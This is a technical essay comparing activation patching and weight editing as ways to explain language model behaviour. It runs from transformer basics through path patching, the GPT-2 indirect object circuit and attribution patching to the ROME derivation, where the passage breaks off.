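# Ablating activations and editing weights as ways to explain language model behaviour

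## Activations, weights and what an intervention can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. In a language model, that computation involves weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers and vectors that the model computes from each input, so they change with the input. To investigate why a model completes a sentence the way it does, a researcher can overwrite some activations during a run, or change some weights beforehand, and see how the model then behaves. Both practices are common, and researchers disagree about what each can show.

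### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and the argument depends on how they work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each of these four words as one token. An embedding matrix holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, so the model starts with four vectors, one per position. Each is the initial value of that position's residual stream, the running vector to which every later part of the model adds its output.

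Those later parts come in layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. To update the stream at "in", a head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix $W_V$, uses two further matrices to compute how much weight each position gets, and takes the weighted average of the results. It multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream at "in". A head can use only the current position and earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function to get a long list of neuron activations, multiplies that list by a second matrix $W_2$, and adds the resulting vector to the stream.

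Since each part only adds, the stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $L$ is the number of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this sum the basis for analysing transformers part by part, and the recent survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses it that way.

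At the last position an unembedding matrix turns $h_L$ into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Rome" is the dot product of $h_L$ with the unembedding vector for "Rome". The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is therefore

$$(u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot h_L$$

and because $h_L$ is a sum, this splits into one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP.

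This account has two limitations. First, layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer and before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole stream. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of layer normalisation into neighbouring weights and leave this factor out of their equations. Second, the terms count only direct effects. A head in layer 5 may add nothing directly to the "Rome" logit but still affect it greatly, because the head's output changes what the MLP in layer 9 computes.

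### The expression W c(x)

Every head and MLP adds a vector of the form $W c(x)$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the input. For a head, $W$ is the output matrix $W_O$ and $c(x)$ is the weighted average of value vectors. For an MLP, $W$ is $W_2$ and $c(x)$ is the list of neuron activations (ignoring the constant bias vector). For a single neuron, $W$ is one column of $W_2$ and $c(x)$ is that neuron's activation, a single number.

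The split between weights and activations depends partly on where one divides the computation. Other weights acting on the stream produce $c(x)$, so editing $W_1$ changes $c(x)$. But at any given point of division, $W$ stays the same across inputs, while the model computes $c(x)$ anew for each input.

An intervention on the activation replaces $c(x)$ with some other value $c'$ during a run. That value might be zero, an average over many inputs, or what the same component computed on "The Louvre is in". An intervention on the weights replaces $W$ with $W'$ before any run. The resulting changes to the stream are

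$$\text{overwrite: } W\,(c' - c(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{edit: } (W' - W)\,c(x)$$

The effect of overwriting an activation with $c'$ depends on how far $c'$ is from the value the model would have computed. The effect of editing weights depends on $c(x)$ itself, so it varies with the input and is zero on any input where the component is inactive.

Suppose, for illustration, that one MLP neuron has activation 3 at "Colosseum", 0.5 at "in" and 0 at the other two positions, and that its column of $W_2$ is the vector $w$. Suppose too that its activation is 2 at the last word of a later prompt, "Tickets for the Colosseum". This is what the neuron adds to the stream:

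| | The | Colosseum | is | in | later prompt, last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 3w | 0 | 0.5w | 2w |
| Activation set to zero at "Colosseum", in this run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5w | 2w |
| Column w set to zero in the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overwrite applies to one position in one run and changes no parameters, while the edit applies to every position of every prompt, including the tokens the model generates. After the edit, the neuron's activation at "Colosseum" in this prompt is still 3, because nothing upstream has changed, but it no longer has any effect. In both cases the later layers compute from the altered stream.

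A researcher can overwrite an activation only at chosen positions in chosen prompts, or repeat the overwrite at every position of every prompt. A weight edit affects the computation at all positions and for all inputs, because they all use the same matrix.

### Why observation is not enough

Examining what a model's activations contain is simpler than intervening on them. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that later layers use it, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts among the method's main limitations.

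In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, uses the information that a probe can find in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the probe's directions out of BERT's final-layer activations, and repeated this until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged when the words were unmasked (94.0% before, 94.2% after) and lowered it slightly when they were masked (57.7% to 56.9%). Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut unmasked accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.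 Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property harmed BERT's predictions.

When an intervention along a probe's direction has no effect, the reason can lie in the probe as well as in the model. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes for people's year of birth to activations in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They then swapped one person's value for another's along each probe's direction in activation space. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. For the probe that fitted the data best, an ordinary least-squares regression, the squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the direction from a regularised probe, which fitted the birth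 years less closely, reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained on the outcome of the swaps reduced it to 6.4.

Their explanation is short. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight that the regression assigns is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations along that direction, $\lambda$ the strength of regularisation and $n$ the number of examples. With $\lambda = 0$, a direction along which the activations hardly vary gets a huge weight from even a trace of chance correlation. Testing the probe on fresh names would expose that kind of overfitting. It isn't a general safeguard, though: in a small transformer where the researchers could fit the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, and so had no sampling noise, the unregularised probe's directions were just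 as inert.

A probe can also mix directions that the model uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into features (learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time). Ablating 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and ablating 54 such features flipped 27%. Ablating a set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The probe had therefore picked up features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone could not show which ones they were.

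### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can intervene on a component to test whether it is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a component as *necessary* if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

The usual tests use a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a matched corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Noising puts a component's corrupted activation into the clean run. If "Rome" is no longer the top prediction, the component was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run. If "Rome" becomes the top prediction again, the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour. This is a weaker sense of sufficiency than the definition suggests, because the rest of the network is still running. If the corrupted prompt is "The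 Louvre is in", the model can still treat the text as English and name a place, so the restored activation only has to supply the difference between the two landmarks.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. In one version, component C gives the right answer only when A and B both carry the right signal. Corrupting A breaks the answer, so A is necessary, but restoring A in a run where both are corrupted doesn't fix the answer because B is still wrong. In a second version, C needs only one of the two. Restoring A then fixes the answer, but corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still carries the signal. Someone who ran only the noising test on this second circuit would conclude that A plays no part. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that when behaviour survives amnesic probing, the model may hold a second copy of the removed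 information or have another route to the answer.

In practice, effects come in degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary if replacing its activation with an average reduces the model's score on a grammatical agreement task to near zero. A different replacement value or set of prompts could change which components count as necessary. The same definitions apply to weights, but a weight ablation removes the component for every input, including inputs nobody tested.

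### Interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his formal theory of causation. Each rung is a type of question. *Association* asks whether A goes along with B in observed data, and this is where probes belong. *Intervention* asks whether changing A changes B. *Counterfactual* questions concern a single case: for this input, would changing A have changed B? Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. (The paper's own illustration of the limits of probing is unlucky. It reports that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, when Elazar and colleagues found a large one; phrase boundaries would have made the point.)

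In the paper's notation, an intervention on the activations at layer $l$ is

$$p(y \mid do(a^{(l)} = a'))$$

the distribution of outputs $y$ when a researcher sets those activations to $a'$. A counterfactual about a model with other parameters is

$$y_{\theta \leftarrow \theta'}$$

the output that this same input would have produced had the parameters $\theta$ encoded different knowledge. It is tempting to conclude that claims about weights sit higher on the ladder than claims about activations. They don't. The paper puts $p(y \mid do(\theta = \theta'))$, the effect of actually editing the weights, on the same rung as activation patching, and it lists a counterfactual about activations next to the one about parameters. What separates the rungs is whether the claim is about the effect of a change across a set of prompts or about what would have happened in one observed run.

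Joshi and colleagues illustrate a counterfactual by asking whether a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output "Rome" if layer 5 had held the values it takes on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such a question has three steps: infer from the observed run whatever else determined its outcome, make the change, and work out the result with those other factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step. For the same reason, they class necessity as a counterfactual claim and regard noising and denoising together as a practical step towards establishing it rather than proof.

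This seems too strict for a single activation. A transformer's forward pass is deterministic, and a researcher can read every number in it, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer. Running the same prompt again with layer 5 replaced looks like exactly the counterfactual in question. The paper leaves open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

The counterfactual about parameters is harder. If the altered weights $\theta'$ are fully specified, we can run the altered model, but the question "what if the model had learned that the Colosseum is in Paris?" doesn't specify them. Many settings of the weights would produce that answer, and a model that had learned it from its training text would probably differ in other ways too, perhaps in its answers about Roman history or the monuments of Paris. A weight edit produces one of these settings, and success on the target prompt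 doesn't show that training would have reached the same one.

### Three positions

Researchers who favour activation interventions try to explain a behaviour by finding which activations carry the information behind it, using matched prompts that isolate one difference at a time. Those who favour weight interventions argue that what a model has learned is in its weights, so an explanation should predict how a lasting change to the weights would affect the model on every input. The best-known weight intervention is ROME, which rewrites a single fact by editing one MLP matrix. Advocates of parameter decomposition argue that heads, neurons and whole matrices may be the wrong units for either kind of test. They think researchers must first split the weights into a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the model needs on any one input.

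## The case for intervening on activations

The activations at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the main attraction of activation patching as letting the researcher choose which of these to test by choosing the second prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Using "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, while "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum that end with "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts of the model that select which fact about the landmark to recall. Setting the same activations to zero removes all of this information together, so the researcher can't tell which loss caused a fall in performance.

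The overwrite is also temporary, so a researcher can test every head in turn, starting from the same model each time. Because the overwrite can be confined to one position, a researcher can see which later components it affects, patch those next, and so trace a computation through the layers. A weight edit acts at every position at once, which makes tracing much harder.

### Origins in causal analysis

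Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, which studies how a treatment produces its effect. A drug may improve patients' health partly by lowering their blood pressure, for example. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the same reasoning to language models. A change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, the model's output to health, and a neuron or attention head to blood pressure. To measure the indirect effect through one head, a researcher keeps the original prompt, sets that head to the value it takes on the changed prompt, and measures how the output changes. Vig and colleagues used this method to look for the components behind gender bias in large pretrained models.

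Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used such swaps to test a complete hypothesis about what a network computes. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small causal model. Suppose it is that a network adds three numbers by computing $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$, and that some group of neurons $Z$ holds $S$. Run the network on the base input 1, 2, 3, but give $Z$ the activations it has on the source input 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The test is demanding because 12 is the right answer to neither input (those are 6 and 15), so damage to the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. This swap is an interchange intervention. In a follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the same group required the match to hold for every base input $b$ and source input $s$:

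$$N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)$$

where $N$ is the network and $H$ the hypothesis. For a language model nobody can check every pair, so in practice researchers check a sample.

### Runs, replacements and paths

A standard patching experiment takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes for denoising. Researchers first run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output. Finally, they run the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation restored from the clean run, and compare the output with that of the second run. Noising swaps the roles of the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each component shows where restoring or corrupting an activation affects the output.

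Activation ablation doesn't need a matched prompt. The researcher replaces the activation with zero (zero ablation), with its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on some other prompt (resample ablation). Resample ablation with a matched corrupted prompt is the same as noising. The choice of replacement can matter a good deal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 when the landmark is Italian and 9 when it is French. Mean ablation sets it to 10, a shift of 1, which removes the information about the country. Zero ablation shifts it by 9 or 11. Later layers have only received values near 10 from this neuron, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the country.

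All of these methods change everything downstream of the component. If patching head A changes the output, A may act on the output directly, or it may act through a later head B. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two. It takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
2. Run a second prompt and save the activations.
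3. Run the original prompt with A set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that B would now receive.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that input to B, and let everything after B recompute.

The change in the final output measures the effect of the route from A to B, which passes through the residual stream and any MLPs between them but no other head.

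### Scoring a patch

Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Suppose the logit difference (LD) between "Rome" and "Paris" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised score is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

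The patch closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs, a score of 0.75. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes this fraction as the standard measure. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean the component contributed three quarters of the effect. Activations in a late layer of the clean run already reflect everything the earlier layers did with the clean prompt, so restoring a late component can score close to 1 even when several earlier components were necessary. The scores of different components need not add up to 1, and a component that pushes the model away from the right answer scores below zero.

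Researchers often prefer logit differences to probabilities because, layer normalisation aside, the components' direct contributions to a logit difference add up, while their effects on a probability don't. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.7%. The same contribution can therefore look decisive or negligible depending on the token's initial probability. A logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally, such as one that promotes city names in general.

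Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has its own weakness. The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will tend to bring the two logits closer together. In the example above, a patch that made the logits for Rome and Paris equal would score 0.25, even if it restored no information about the Colosseum. Checking the two logits separately usually reveals this.

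### The indirect object circuit

The best-known demonstration of these tools used together is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher 99.3% of the time.

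Their explanation is a circuit of 26 heads, a subset of the model's components that is responsible for the behaviour. They found most of the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Patching their path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
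| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits | The same patch raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Path into the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before | Path into the S-inhibition heads' values (two heads) or keys (one) |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" | Path into the S-inhibition heads' values (two heads) or keys (two) |
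| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record which word came before | Path into the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing | Path to the logits after ablating all three name movers |

The more closely the query vector at the current position matches the key vector at another, the more an attention head takes from that other position. The value vectors are the content it takes. Patching queries, keys and values separately shows whether one head changes which positions another attends to or what content it takes from them.

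The researchers checked each proposed role by other means. The name movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through each name mover's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This last check uses the heads' weights rather than an intervention, so even the standard example of activation patching depends partly on reading weights.

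The S-inhibition heads show how finely patching can separate information. Their output might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. The researchers patched in outputs from altered sentences that reversed or removed one signal at a time. With both signals intact the logit difference was 3.55. Random names with the positions preserved reduced it to 2.45. Reversing the positions and keeping the name took it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John", and reversing both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits the six conditions with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

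$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for random names. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal also seems to be relative, since patching from sentences with longer openings changed nothing (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

To test the whole circuit, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLPs running. They took the averages from the three-name sentences because averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of all those prompts. The circuit's faithfulness score, which is the gap between its logit difference and the full model's, was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

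Faithfulness was an easy test to pass, since even a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The researchers therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. The disagreement was small when they removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. But when they built the worst sets they could find by adding one head at a time, it reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The model also could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, whose role the researchers did not explain.

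I would still count this as strong evidence for the steps in the table. It is weaker evidence that the table is complete.

### Corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda repeated several published analyses with different settings to test whether the conclusions held. They corrupted prompts either by swapping a key token for a similar one, such as one landmark for another, or by adding random noise to the token's embedding. Causal tracing, an influential method for locating factual recall, uses noise. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with token replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

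Results from the indirect object task suggest why. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept working normally and the two names exchanged roles. When they added noise to that token instead, attention split between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered all of the normalised logit difference under replacement (1.04) but only half under noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged other parts of the mechanism as well as removing the information. It also made one duplicate token head look harmful to the task, though Wang and colleagues had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

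The choice of metric had a more predictable effect. Replacing the second "John" left the right name with an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't lower a probability below zero, so no head could score below −0.03. The researchers counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which here was about −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so it was missed. Under a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected. When the researchers used logit difference instead, they detected both heads under both corruptions.

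The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. Replacing the second "John" revealed one of the three name mover heads. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three under almost every method, because it altered the names that those heads copy. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens, measuring logit difference, and trying several choices of token. Their experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

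### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, there are 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For noising, the estimate is

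$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a$ is the component's activation and $M$ the metric, such as the logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the effect of a tiny change in $a$, and the formula assumes that the effect keeps growing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value.

That assumption fails badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention to one word depends on a score through a sigmoid function, and corrupting the prompt lowers the score from 6 to 0. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about −0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the linear estimate of the change is only −0.015. A researcher ranking components by that estimate would probably dismiss one that matters.

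Cancellation can also hide a component. If a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the second number by 10% reduces the estimated effect to 0.1. To deal with saturation, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only after that point. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They recommend using the whole procedure to rank components, then checking the highest-ranked ones with real patching. This check removes false positives, but it can't recover a component that was ranked too low to be checked.

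Reported agreement between the approximation and exact patching varies widely. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed and colleagues (2023) patched the connections between components and found that the correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$) and the approximation overstated effects about twofold. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and text, and found no significant correlation between the two methods in one of them, π0.5 ($r = 0.089$).

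Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error in the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric. Since $H$ describes the metric's response to the patch, it depends on the whole network after the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function hardly predicts it (correlation 0.04), and correcting with that local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the right correction term takes one extra backward pass. When the ratio of that term's size to the size of $\hat{\Delta}$ is near or above 1, the estimate is unreliable.

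In the sigmoid example this ratio is about 3, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. But adding the correction only moves the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, because the change in the score is too large for a single step. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into smaller steps and correct each one. Five steps bring the estimate to −0.488, close to the true −0.498. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

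The errors may also be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the test error in GPT-2 to four components, which suggests that researchers could patch a few components exactly and correct the rest with little compute.

### Interventions on a production model

Heads and neurons often serve several unrelated functions, so recent work intervenes on features instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a replacement for its MLPs that uses 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced how these features influenced one another, and treated the resulting graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model.

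The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph showed both routes. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unaffected. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". As in Geiger's test, the two-step hypothesis predicted this specific new answer, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced.

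A study of rhyming shows the value of intervening at a single position. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect, which a weight edit could not have shown. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

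These interventions are cruder than patching between matched prompts. The researchers often set features to a negative multiple of their original value, a value the model would not normally produce. Their procedure also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features agree with the graph automatically. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's final output.

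Anthropic published a larger test in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, its method finds a direction in the residual stream that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Like attribution patching, the method uses gradients to find these directions, but it tests them with real interventions. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure the activation's coordinates along the two concepts' directions, exchange those coordinates and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, though the prompt names neither animal.

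Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have worked simply because the "ant" direction contains some of "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model computes the animal first and then the number of legs.

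The same technique can show where a model does not use information. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in both cases, so observing activations alone would not have revealed this difference.

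### What the holders concede

Heimersheim and Nanda write that activation patching always depends on a distribution of prompts and supports no claims about behaviour outside it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and offer their case studies as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts.

Wang and colleagues used the indirect object circuit to correctly predict a failure on prompts unlike those used to find it. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they guessed that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was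 not the cause. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the sentences used to find the circuit, and the researchers say that their analysis does not cover what happens then.

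## The case for editing weights

A model's weights store what it has learned, which is why it can answer "Rome" again tomorrow when the question is worded differently. Researchers who favour weight interventions therefore want to test claims about what a model has learned by editing its weights. If a particular matrix stores a particular fact, they should be able to calculate a change to that matrix that replaces the fact with another. The edited model should then follow the new fact on prompts that weren't used to calculate the change.

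Restoring an MLP's output at "Colosseum" by patching shows that later layers respond to that vector, but not how the weights produce it from the landmark's name.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt at such a test in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. They hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name. They also proposed that any one of these layers could store any fact. To test this, they tried to write false facts into a single layer with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). On the project's web page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. A model that has only memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can repeat the sentence, but one that knows it should also send someone visiting the tower to Rome,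 and should still place the Louvre in Paris.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

ROME builds on an account of MLPs by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The *key* $k_i$ is the row of $W_1$ that feeds neuron $i$, and the *value* $v_i$ is that neuron's column of $W_2$. The better $h$ matches $k_i$, the more of $v_i$ the neuron adds.

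To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model. For each one they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the texts often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

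The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to see which token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The account has held up fairly well since then. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons favourably with features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool trained specifically to find interpretable features.

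Single neurons are still poor units for storing facts. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. In ROME, Meng and colleagues therefore moved the key one step later, to the whole list of neuron activations, which the first section called $c(x)$. The value is the vector that $W_2$ produces from it. On this view, $W_2$ is a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a single matrix maps many keys to their values and each association is spread over all the matrix's entries.

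### Deriving the ROME edit

Suppose we want the model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". Meng and colleagues first pick a layer using causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching. They then find a key and a value and store the pair.

The key $k_*$ has to represent the Eiffel Tower in any context. The researchers run the model on texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random opening of 2 to 10 tokens, and record the neuron activations at the last token, "Tower". Then they average over 50 such texts:

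$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

where $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ an opening, and $k(\cdot)$ the list of activations.

The value $v_*$ has to make the model say "Rome". The researchers overwrite the MLP's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $z$, let the later layers run, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

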